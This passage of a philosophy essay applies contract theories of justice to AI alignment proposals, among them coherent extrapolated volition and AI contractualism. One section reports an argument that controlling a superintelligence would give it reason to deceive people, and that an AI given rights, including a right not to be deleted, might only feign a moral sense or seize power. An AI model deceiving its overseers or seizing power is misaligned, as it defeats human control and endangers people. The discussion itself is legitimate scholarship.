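On Lister's account, justice exists to create mutual recognition, so people who cannot recognise anyone as an equal have no claim to it unless they once had that capacity or will develop it. He agrees with Nussbaum that people who cannot state a plan of life may still be capable of complex forms of reciprocity. He accepts that our duties to those who remain excluded are duties of humanity. He thinks justice can demand more if it covers fewer people, and he observes that Nussbaum, who extended it to more people,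 recognised that doing so might mean replacing the difference principle with an "ample social minimum".

This is close to what Hume said about his weak creatures, although Lister's circle is much wider. In *Disability and Contractual Expectations*, Jonas-Sébastien Beaudry (2021) argues that such exclusions are more than a marginal defect of social contract theory and show at least that it needs ideals of trusteeship and care. Rawls already had part of this idea when he compared the parties to trustees, since a trustee can act for someone who cannot negotiate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* likewise separates the question of who can be a party to the contract from that of whom its principles cover.

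### Future generations

People who will live in two hundred years can neither help nor harm us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* calls this asymmetry of power permanent, whereas power among contemporaries can shift. Red Cloud's people, for example, might have acquired rifles. A bargain for mutual advantage therefore gives future people nothing unless someone alive now wants them to benefit.

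Rawls's veil hides from the parties which generation they belong to, but this may not help, because he also assumes they know they all belong to the same one. Suppose each generation starts with 100 and can save 10, which gives the next generation an extra 20. The table shows what a generation has left for itself.

| | The previous generation saved | The previous generation did not save |
|---|---|---|
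| It saves | 110 | 90 |
| It does not save | 120 | 100 |

The parties do not know whether their predecessors saved, but nothing they decide can change that. Either way, they are better off by 10 if they save nothing. Every generation would reason the same way, so all would end up with 100, although all but the first could have had 110.

Rawls's first solution was to change the motive by making the parties heads of families who care about their descendants. HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice* quotes him describing them as representatives of "family lines" with "ties of sentiment across generations". They remain disinterested in one another, but each now has a reason to save. Barry thought this made justice depend on affection, so that "the limits of caring are the limits of justice". It would follow that if nobody cared about people in the distant future, no one could treat them unjustly.

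Jane English, a philosopher who had studied with Rawls at Harvard, criticised the solution in *Justice between generations* (1977). *Jane English on Rawls and duties to future generations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out three of her objections. First, Rawls had wanted to assume as little as possible about the parties' feelings, but family affection is a large assumption. Second, not everyone has children, so family affection cannot explain why people in general should save. Third, Rawls did not say how much the heads of families cared. English asked whether they would starve to send their children to college or merely drive a Datsun instead of a Buick. Rawls had made much the same objection to Perry's appeal to benevolence, so he could hardly rely on an unspecified amount of affection himself.

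English proposed to change the representation instead, by bringing together parties from different generations. Each party would then have a reason to protect later generations, because it might belong to one. In the example, though, saving reduces the first generation from 100 to 90, so parties who used maximin would forbid it. English therefore proposed requiring savings only from the better-off members of a generation, to benefit the worst-off members of later ones. She thought this would usually produce slow progress, because keeping machines oiled and writing down what people know takes much less effort than starting again.

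According to the forum post, her criticisms persuaded Rawls to give up the heads of families. But he did not adopt her mixed assembly. In 1971 he had already dismissed a gathering of all generations because it would "stretch fantasy too far". Brandstedt (2016), in *The Savings Problem in the Original Position*, adds that an assembly of possible people would have to vote on principles that determine which of them will exist. Rawls kept parties from a single generation and required them to agree on a savings principle that they would want all previous generations to have followed.

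Under this condition, the parties can no longer hope to get 120 by saving nothing and spending what their predecessors saved. They have to compare a rule under which everyone saves, which gives them 110, with one under which nobody does, which gives them 100. Rawls could therefore keep the parties disinterested and still derive a duty to save.

The first generation remains a problem, because it has no predecessors and would get 90. A party that weighed its chances might ignore this, since only one generation can be first, but a party that used maximin could not. In a 2024 article, Picchio argues that the objection disappears once one describes the parties' reasoning properly. Brandstedt worries instead that, while Rawls's other conditions are general, this one seems to have no purpose except to produce savings.

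Brandstedt would rather add to the list of primary goods. People who work on a cure for cancer or keep up a religious tradition want others to continue after they die, so a party has a reason to secure a future in which others can do so. This is an ingenious way to get disinterested parties to save, and it does not depend on their having children. But it protects future people because present projects need them, so a society might keep its traditions alive and still leave its descendants poor.

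Barry favoured something close to Rawls's later condition, and he argued that anyone who accepts it must stop using Hume's circumstances of justice to limit who has a claim. *Sustainability and intergenerational justice* (Barry 1997) starts from the fundamental equality of human beings. People should not be worse off because of circumstances they are not responsible for, and nobody is responsible for being born late. It is therefore unjust to leave later generations a planet that offers fewer opportunities than we have. Barry measures what we owe them by opportunities to live well, not by satisfied desires, because people who grew up without forests might not miss them.

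### Foreigners

Some foreigners can benefit or threaten a country's citizens, so a bargain does not exclude all foreigners, but it gives the most to those with oil, armies or large markets. If C lives in a poor country that produces nothing A and B want, he is no better off than he was as their neighbour.

Rawls's theory also leaves C out of the original agreement in this case, because the parties represent members of a single society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls still recognised human rights and natural duties between all human beings, but did not think they could settle what fellow members of a society owe one another. As Lister describes Rawls's view, peoples must not harm one another and must help those in particularly bad conditions, but the difference principle does not apply between them.

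Mutual disinterest does not explain this limit. If the parties represented everyone in the world and did not know their nationality, they would have the same self-interested reason to consider C as to consider B. Barry adds that even behind this worldwide veil, they might prefer a world in which people owe more to their fellow citizens. A rule that favours one's own country is impartial if people everywhere could accept it, but a rule that favours rich countries would be less likely to meet that condition.

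One defence of Rawls is that the world has no basic structure, because no shared political system creates and enforces property and contracts. Lister discusses Arash Abizadeh's reply. If a basic structure matters because it deeply affects people's lives, the global economy does that too. If it matters because it coerces people, states also coerce foreigners when border police keep them out. And if it matters because cooperation cannot be fair without common rules, the lack of one is a reason to create it.

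Lister accepts this last view. He thinks that a rich country has a duty to help build fair international institutions even if others do nothing, but no duty to share its wealth equally until those institutions can assure it that others would do the same. Reciprocity then covers more countries than a bargain would, since poor countries need not have anything to offer. However, the rich country has a selfish reason to build slowly, because the expensive duties begin only when the institutions work. Lister limits how much it must sacrifice to build them, so how long it can delay depends heavily on where he sets that limit.

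### Animals

Barry denies that a dog trained to obey rules thereby takes part in a moral practice in return for good treatment. A theory of mutual advantage therefore gives no one a direct duty to avoid hurting the dog. This result is doubtful, since many people who reject C's exclusion do so because he can suffer, and a dog can suffer too.

Barry thought an original position could in principle include representatives of every creature that can feel, who would negotiate without knowing their species. He thought this hardly stranger than a meeting of everyone who has ever lived or ever will. But it is hard to know what rules someone would choose if they might be a human being, a cat or a flea. Rawls's primary goods would not help them choose, since other animals have no use for income or the vote.

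Barry doubted that imagining oneself as an animal helps much. Someone who condemns bear-baiting because he would suffer if he were a bear has said only that bears suffer, and has added a puzzle about whether he could be a bear. Peter Singer, who wrote *Animal Liberation*, wanted equal consideration for the interests of animals and humans. Barry found that principle highly controversial but thought much weaker ones would be enough, since anyone who gives animal suffering even a little weight has to object to many farms and laboratories.

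In a 1971 book, David Richards used his own version of the original position. He excluded animals from it but tried to protect them through the parties' motives. His contractors know that people generally have some sympathy for animals and that those who are cruel to animals tend to be cruel to people. Barry replied that people feel this sympathy mainly for pets. He added that most animal suffering in modern societies comes from the pursuit of profit or scientific publication, and that a worker in a chicken shed need not be a sadist.

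Richards included human beings who cannot make moral choices, so Barry asked why he excluded animals for lacking that ability. Richards answered that race and nationality are matters of luck from a moral point of view, but being human is not. Barry thought he could as sensibly call himself lucky not to be one of the Queen's corgis as lucky not to be a slave girl in ancient Egypt. He raised the same difficulty for Rawls, who extended equal justice to infants because they could take part in the agreement if circumstances were different. It is hard to see why a trustee could represent a day-old child but not a monkey.

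Rawls thought that animals' capacity for pleasure and pain creates duties of compassion and humanity toward them, but that a contract theory could not naturally include these duties. Barry called this "perhaps not an unreasonable place to come out". He also noticed an odd result of combining this view with Rawls's assumption that the parties are heads of families. If the living did not care about their remote descendants, their only reason not to poison the planet would be that the poison would also hurt future animals.

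Barry's theory does not give animals a claim of justice either. In a note to a 1999 version of his essay on sustainability, Barry says his conception of justice, though wide, leaves out obligations to animals and to nature. Robert Garner, in *Much ado about nothing?* (2012), concludes that justice as impartiality offers animals relatively little. Under this theory, concern for animals is one human idea of the good among others, like the environmentalist's concern for the snail darter. Citizens may vote to protect hens, but if they vote against it after a fair debate, the result is not an injustice to the hens under Barry's theory.

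## Which motive extrapolated volition assumes for AI

Barry left the treatment of hens to citizens, who vote with whatever prejudices and false beliefs they have. Someone designing a very powerful AI could instead ask what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should work this out for all of humanity and act on the wishes that people would then share.

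Yudkowsky distinguishes a person's volition from his decisions. Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, but asks for the wrong one. Someone who knows where the diamond is and hands Fred the empty box has done what he asked without helping him. Fred's volition is for the other box, since he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was. To extrapolate a volition is to work out what a person would want after changes like learning where the diamond is, though most of these changes are much larger.

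He meant this only as a starting point. The AI would work out what humankind wants, and the answer might be a different procedure, a constitution or no such AI. He also wrote that he might scrap the idea in 2005. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, keeps the idea but advises against using it for the first advanced AI a project builds, because nobody is likely to get something so complicated right at the first attempt.

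Yudkowsky does not use Barry's distinction between mutual advantage and impartiality, so applying it to his proposal takes some interpretation. One can separate the designers, who decide whose wills count, from the idealised people whose wills the AI predicts, much as Freeman separated citizens from the parties. The designers could act out of fairness while the idealised people cared only about themselves, or the other way round.

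### Whose wills count

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to consult everyone alive, which he put at six billion people. He thought this was fair, because programmers are ordinary people who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He also wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over how the AI starts out. These reasons can conflict, because fairness is a reason to include people who have no power, while fear of a fight is a reason to include only those who could start one.

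Selfish people would like the AI to serve them alone. Yudkowsky imagines a man named Dennis, who thinks it fair that he should own the world. Yudkowsky asks everyone else how to handle such claims, telling them that he will delete their own names from their advice. Since they cannot recommend themselves, he thinks the best general advice they can give is to ignore people like Dennis. This test resembles the veil of ignorance but is weaker, because the proposer still knows who he is and can favor himself without using his name. Rawls's rich man could call welfare taxes unjust, and Dennis could recommend that whoever owns the most computers should decide.

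Yudkowsky also imagines programmers from al-Qaeda who can build a superintelligence but fear that a mistake of theirs will ruin the future of Islam. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was building one. He would never agree to implement the Qur'an, so they need advice that each side could accept from the other. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to extrapolate his own will and to include the whole world. This reasoning requires the programmers to doubt their own wisdom, but not to care about unbelievers. Their motive is caution rather than a wish for advantage or for terms that others can accept. But the argument has no force for programmers who are sure they are right or simply want to rule, and Yudkowsky sets their projects aside.

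The case on Arbital mixes appeals to fairness with appeals to keeping the peace in the same way. Young children and uncontacted tribes count because it seems unfair to ignore living people who have no power, because they will live in the future that the AI shapes, and because the children's relatives might take offence. The dead do not count, even those who helped to make AI possible, partly because they cannot rebuke anyone for leaving them out. Other mammals do not count either, partly because they might have very strange wishes and people who care about animals can use their own influence to protect them. Another argument is that animals do not sponsor the project and will not get angry if it leaves them out, which is much the same reason Hume gave for denying rights to his weak creatures.

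C, who produces nothing and cannot hurt anyone, does better than he would in a bargain because he is alive and his will counts as much as A's. People living two hundred years from now have no vote and depend on what the living want for them, as they did when Rawls made the parties heads of families. Infants are a difficult case because, as Yudkowsky points out, a six-month-old's mind contains no plan to grow into an adult. An AI that followed each person's will separately might turn infants into something else. Yudkowsky would rather let the idealised majority decide for them, which makes everyone else something like their trustees.

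A reader's comment on the Arbital page objects that equal votes are a poor way to prevent a fight. To remove everyone's incentive to defect, the designers would have to give each person enough influence to make cooperation worthwhile, but equal votes would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. If A is one of the few people who can build the AI, and he could get 50 by building it for himself but only 45 if equal votes led to Z, he would do better to go ahead alone. The commenter adds that people may still fight over shares even if AI makes everyone very rich. Wealth may be enough for people who only want happy, normal lives, but many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and those wishes compete for resources.

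This is Barry's dispute about baselines in a new setting. Giving A votes that reflect his power would secure his cooperation, but equal votes are easier to justify to B. The designers can defend equal votes on both grounds only as long as the powerful will accept them.

### How the AI idealises each will

Rawls withholds knowledge from the parties, as Weidinger and colleagues did from some of the people who chose principles for an AI assistant. Yudkowsky gives people more knowledge, so an idealised A knows that he is A, how scarce his talent is and how little B could get without him. In terms of Barry's two questions, extrapolated people know who they are, as Gauthier's bargainers and Scanlon's choosers do, but Yudkowsky does not stipulate their motive. They start with whatever concern for others they already have, and may gain or lose some as they reflect.

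Rawls objected that nobody could tell how benevolent Perry's choosers were, and the same objection applies to extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky has a partial answer, because his AI would try to find out by modelling each person's mind. It would treat the strength of A's concern for B as a fact about A, though that fact may be unwelcome.

Even slight concern for B can change whether A accepts Z. If A cares only about his own income, he refuses it. If he also gives B's income a weight of one fifth, he prefers Z, which is then worth 54 to him, to a breakdown, which is worth 52. Any weight above one seventh is enough. He would still much rather have X, which is worth 95 to him at a weight of one fifth.

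| What idealised A wants | Does he prefer Z to no agreement? | Which arrangement does he like best? |
|---|---|---|
| The most income for himself | No | X |
| His own income plus a fifth of B's | Yes | X |
| Terms that B could not reasonably reject | Yes, if B's claim to Z is strong enough | Y or Z, depending on the strength of B's claim |

More knowledge will not necessarily move A from the first row to the last. He may learn what it is like to live on 25 and come to sympathise with B, or he may learn how badly B needs the agreement and hold out for X. Yudkowsky also asks what people would want if they "were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together", and these parts of his formula look more promising.

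Yudkowsky illustrates the wish to be a better person with another story about Fred, who has decided to kill a man named Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and that someone has to stop him, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would look back on his plan with horror. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition.

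The AI gives more weight to the part of Fred that already disapproves of hatred, rather than adding a concern for Steve, so the moral motive in this story is Fred's own. Someone who wished he were more ruthless would presumably move in the opposite direction. Yudkowsky thinks the wish to be better is probably common to all cultures, though he calls his own intuition worthless as evidence. He uses "grown up farther together" to mean that the AI should take account of how people influence one another, including the influences that make them nicer. He does not ask it to look equally hard for influences that make people nasty, which gives morality a slight advantage.

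Arbital's list of changes to an individual's will is more limited. The AI imagines that the person knows more, has considered more arguments, understands himself better, and has somewhat more self-control. The wish to be a better person is no longer a separate item. It can return through self-control, but Arbital acknowledges that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. A moves towards fair terms if his better side gains control, but nothing in the list guarantees that it will.

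Yudkowsky answers the objection that most human beings are too nasty for extrapolated volition to work by pointing out that anyone disgusted by human behaviour is judging it with a human mind. The AI extrapolates that ability to judge along with everything else. This shows that people can recognise better behaviour than their own, but not that they would choose it, because A may agree that X is unfair to B and still want X.

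Suppose, however, that reflection does turn A into someone who wants terms that B could not reasonably reject. Z is then open, and if B needs 45 to pay for his medicine, A has good reason to accept it. But the impartiality then comes from the idealisation, which has made A one of Scanlon's choosers before A and B agree. Rawls got impartiality from the veil and Barry assumed it, but Yudkowsky has to predict what people will come to want, and the prediction could be false.

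The real A may also protest. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a person's extrapolated wish to his present self. The distance is short if the person would readily agree to the wish, medium if he would need a long education first, and long if he could not understand it at all. Yudkowsky puts Fred's change of heart at a medium distance. He also says people should not extrapolate their friends' wishes beyond a short distance, because they are bad at it and too fond of interfering in other people's lives.

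Barry's demand for a steady motive to comply matters less here, because a superintelligence might be able to bring Z about even if the real A did not want to cooperate. But the people who build the AI, or who could stop others from building it, would still need a reason to let it do so.

### How the AI combines the wills

Yudkowsky expects reflection to remove some disagreements, because people often disagree about facts or have not thought a problem through, but it will not remove all of them. He also thinks that kind wishes reinforce one another more easily than hostile ones. Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everyone well, so their wishes reinforce each other, while Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things.

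The AI acts where wishes are coherent, which means that many idealised people strongly agree and few strongly disagree. A strong and clear preference of 10 per cent of humankind might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also makes it easier to block an action than to approve one. For example, if our wiser selves would value cheesecake for reasons we cannot understand, the AI should not fill our lives with it, but should probably stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

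Where people's wishes do not cohere, the AI should leave things alone. Arbital's example is that nearly everyone would object to an AI that turned them into paperclips, while people might never agree about pizza toppings. Leaving things alone is sensible for pizza, but it is a problem when people disagree about how to share something. If A strongly opposes Z and the AI therefore does nothing, A still has 50 and B still has 10. The existing situation becomes the baseline, as it is in justice as mutual advantage, although nobody chose it on those grounds.

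Yudkowsky saw a related problem two days after his first draft. If people had to compromise on the rules themselves, bad rules would be hard to replace, so he suggested that a strong enough majority might rewrite the whole procedure. This would weaken everyone's veto, including A's.

The Arbital page describes another method, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He imagined a parliament in which delegates for rival ethical theories bargain, and each can use much of their limited influence on the decisions they care about most. If delegates for people's idealised wills bargained in this way, those representing a few vegans could protect animals by giving up influence elsewhere, provided the rest of humankind had little to gain from hurting animals. Hens might do better than in an ordinary vote, since a minority that feels strongly can prevail.

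Bargainers need a baseline, and Bostrom's original proposal gave each of them an equal chance of becoming dictator if they failed to agree. This looks harmless for A and B if both care only about their own incomes. Choosing among X, Y and Z, A as dictator would pick X and B would pick Z. A's expected income is then 67.5 and B's is 35, which is much better for B than the 10 he gets with no agreement.

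| Baseline | A expects | B expects | Arrangement selected by Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 50 | 10 | Y |
| Equal division | 20 | 20 | Y |
| Equal chance of being dictator | 67.5 | 35 | Y |

Under the third baseline, only Y benefits both men. Two self-interested bargainers would not reach Z from any of these baselines, so on these figures they would need a different motive to choose it.

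Thomas Cederborg pointed out that the chance of dictatorship becomes disastrous if some people truly want to harm others. Suppose 99 people in 100 want the same good future, which is worth 1 to each of them, and one would like to put all the others in a hell that is worth −100 to each. An empty future is worth 0. If a lottery picked the dictator, each of the 99 could expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

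The others would therefore do better to let the hundredth person use every resource as he liked if he left them out of his hell. A would have lost something by carrying out his threat to wreck B's crops, but this person does not need to make threats, because he would enjoy the hell.

In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the baseline. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, was not clever enough to implement the proposal. The lottery treats everyone equally, so an equal baseline is not always fair. Equal division of goods avoids the difficulty because nobody's share includes the power to torment everybody else. Gauthier's proviso would probably also exclude the hell, since it forbids people from gaining by making others worse off. In either case, before the idealised wills start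 bargaining, the designers have to judge which outcomes people may bring to the bargain.

### If most people are selfish

Yudkowsky considers the possibility that only a fifth of humankind would care about fairness even after extrapolation. The other four fifths would look after themselves, so they would not vote for a world in which they suffered. But they might allow anyone with enough computing power to create and torture conscious beings. They might also exclude the fair-minded minority from later decisions.

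Yudkowsky refused to rule this out in advance. He thought that programmers who wrote a bill of rights into the AI would be taking over the world, however good their intentions. He would allow them to switch the AI off before its final start, or to appoint a "Last Judge" who looks at the result and can only accept or reject it. If the attempt failed, they could try something else, such as extrapolating an idealised human being with an initial push towards altruism, but they would then have supplied the moral motive themselves. He would allow them about three attempts, because programmers who tried many versions could pick the one they liked.

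In Arbital's more elaborate check, the AI extrapolates everyone's volition, then separately extrapolates the volition of the project's contributors, weighted by how much each contributed. The idealised contributors vote for or against the first result. If they vote against it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but discards any part of a person's will that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors vote on this second result too, and if they reject it, the AI shuts down. To stop people from adjusting their wishes to pass the check, the AI also deletes any worry about the check from their predicted reasoning, which amounts to a very small veil of ignorance.

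The contributors' veto rewards people for what they bring to the project, as a bargain would, and leaves C with no say at that stage. The rule for discarding parts of wills is closer to reciprocity. Lister thought A's duty to share depends on whether B would share in A's place, and the AI would ask everybody a similar question. Being weak does not make someone fail this test. Anyone who does fail it has little ground to complain, since he would have ignored everyone else if he could.

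But this argument justifies only ignoring the torturer's wishes. Lister also held that people may not torture a torturer for a small benefit, and the selfish majority still has an interest in avoiding pain after the AI discards some of their wishes. The artificial beings they might have tortured have no vote at any stage, so their safety depends entirely on other people's concern for them.

### Contracts for AI

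Other writers propose that AI should follow an agreement among the people it affects. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, start from the terms people would reach if they could bargain with perfect information and unlimited time. An AI can rarely work out these terms in full, so it should use shortcuts when they are good enough. It might follow an existing rule, ask what would happen if everyone did the same, or simulate a negotiation between the people concerned.

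They introduce this as a fair process that stops one party from imposing its views on the others, which Barry could have accepted. They then define a contract as an agreement that self-interested agents join because each expects to do better than with its best outside option, provided that nobody uses deception, manipulation or coercion. This is justice as mutual advantage with some limits on how people may bargain. In their formal version, the AI chooses the method m that maximises the expected value of

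Δu₁(xₘ) × Δu₂(xₘ) × … × Δu_N(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)

Here xₘ is the arrangement the method leads to, each Δu is one person's gain compared with not cooperating, and C is the cost of using the method. Nash's rule maximises the product of these gains, so an AI that ignored C would select Y for A and B.

The N people are everyone the arrangement affects, whether or not anyone needs their consent. If C is one of them, the formula gives him a share, just as Nash's rule would. Levine and colleagues therefore combine a self-interested motive with an inclusive rule about who takes part. Gauthier would ask why A should bargain with someone who has nothing to offer, and the formula contains no answer.

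In a note, Levine and colleagues say that the AI could instead look for terms that nobody could reasonably reject, and that much of their account would still hold. That is true of their main idea, using shortcuts to save effort, but the change would matter to A and B because it could make Z acceptable. The shortcuts can also give conflicting results. They suggest that an AI might by default give everyone's welfare equal weight, and if income measures welfare, that default selects X.

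The researchers tested the idea by giving language models 240 cases that an AI assistant might face, such as whether to open a colleague's protected file when it cannot reach her to ask. In the easy cases, an ordinary rule gave the right answer. In the hard ones, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. Models told to follow rules answered quickly but did badly on the hard cases. Models that simulated a bargain were almost always right but produced much more text. Models that first chose between the two methods came out in between.

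The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves and used simulated bargaining to find them in the hard cases, so simulated bargaining unsurprisingly scored well. The test also cannot distinguish mutual advantage from impartiality. If opening the file helps its owner, she has a selfish reason to consent and no reasonable ground to object. To separate the two, a case would have to require someone powerful to accept less than he could get on his own.

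In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) goes further and makes AI systems parties to the contract. She argues that people will not be able to control a superintelligence forever, and that trying to gives it a reason to deceive them. She would instead offer advanced AI systems legal rights, including a right not to be deleted and ownership of the computing resources they need. In return, they would obey the law, pay taxes and help make everyone richer. She compares the gains from this arrangement with a conflict that might destroy humanity.

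This is close to Hobbes, and it raises the Foole's question of why an AI should keep the agreement after it has received its rights. Sekatskaya hopes the AI would have a moral sense it did not want to lose, just as a decent person would refuse a pill that made him stop caring about babies. But she thinks the contract could hold even if the AI were only pretending to have a moral sense, because other AI systems would have an interest in stopping any one of them from seizing power, a war would be risky, and the machines would depend on people for electricity and computer chips.

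These are good reasons for an AI that needs human beings. Sekatskaya concedes that an advanced system might eventually automate all the physical work it depends on. If several such systems could also keep the peace among themselves, people would be in C's position, with little to offer the systems and no way to hurt them. People's safety would then depend on the moral sense that the contract was supposed to make unnecessary.

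### A floor instead of an agreement

An agreement can also be bad because the people who make it have bad values. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue against contractualist proposals for AI on the grounds that a procedure may endorse its participants' values. They cite estimates that about 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent punishment at home in a given month, and that about 30 per cent of adults think physical punishment is necessary to bring up a child.

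The objection is stronger against bargaining than against Scanlon's test. Adults could agree among themselves to hit their children, and all of them might think they benefit from the agreement. Under Scanlon's test, a child, or someone speaking for the child, could still reasonably reject it. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the outcome would depend on what parents would think if they knew more about the harm, and on how much weight the children's own idealised wills had relative to their parents'.

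Kazeev and Phan welcome Yudkowsky's move from what people choose now to what they would choose on reflection, but complain that his proposal is "volitional all the way down". They argue that because it makes what humanity would want the only standard of what is right, designers would have to solve the entire problem of extrapolation before they could use it. They would instead have an AI aim at competence, meaning that it actually solves people's problems, while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond these fixed requirements, it can adapt to people's different values.

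Yudkowsky criticized proposals of roughly this form in 2004. He complained that everyone seemed to have "Four Great Moral Principles" for AI and that nobody had asked what would happen if the principles were wrong. Kazeev and Phan do consider that possibility, and they want developers to publish each version of the floor and let people challenge it, though someone must still decide which challenges succeed. They also defend the floor as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want, which brings back part of the standard they were trying to avoid.

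Such a floor is much easier to check than an extrapolated will, because people can compare an AI's statements with the facts. It would stop the AI from lying to B about how much he could have got, but it would not determine whether he should get 25, 40 or 45.
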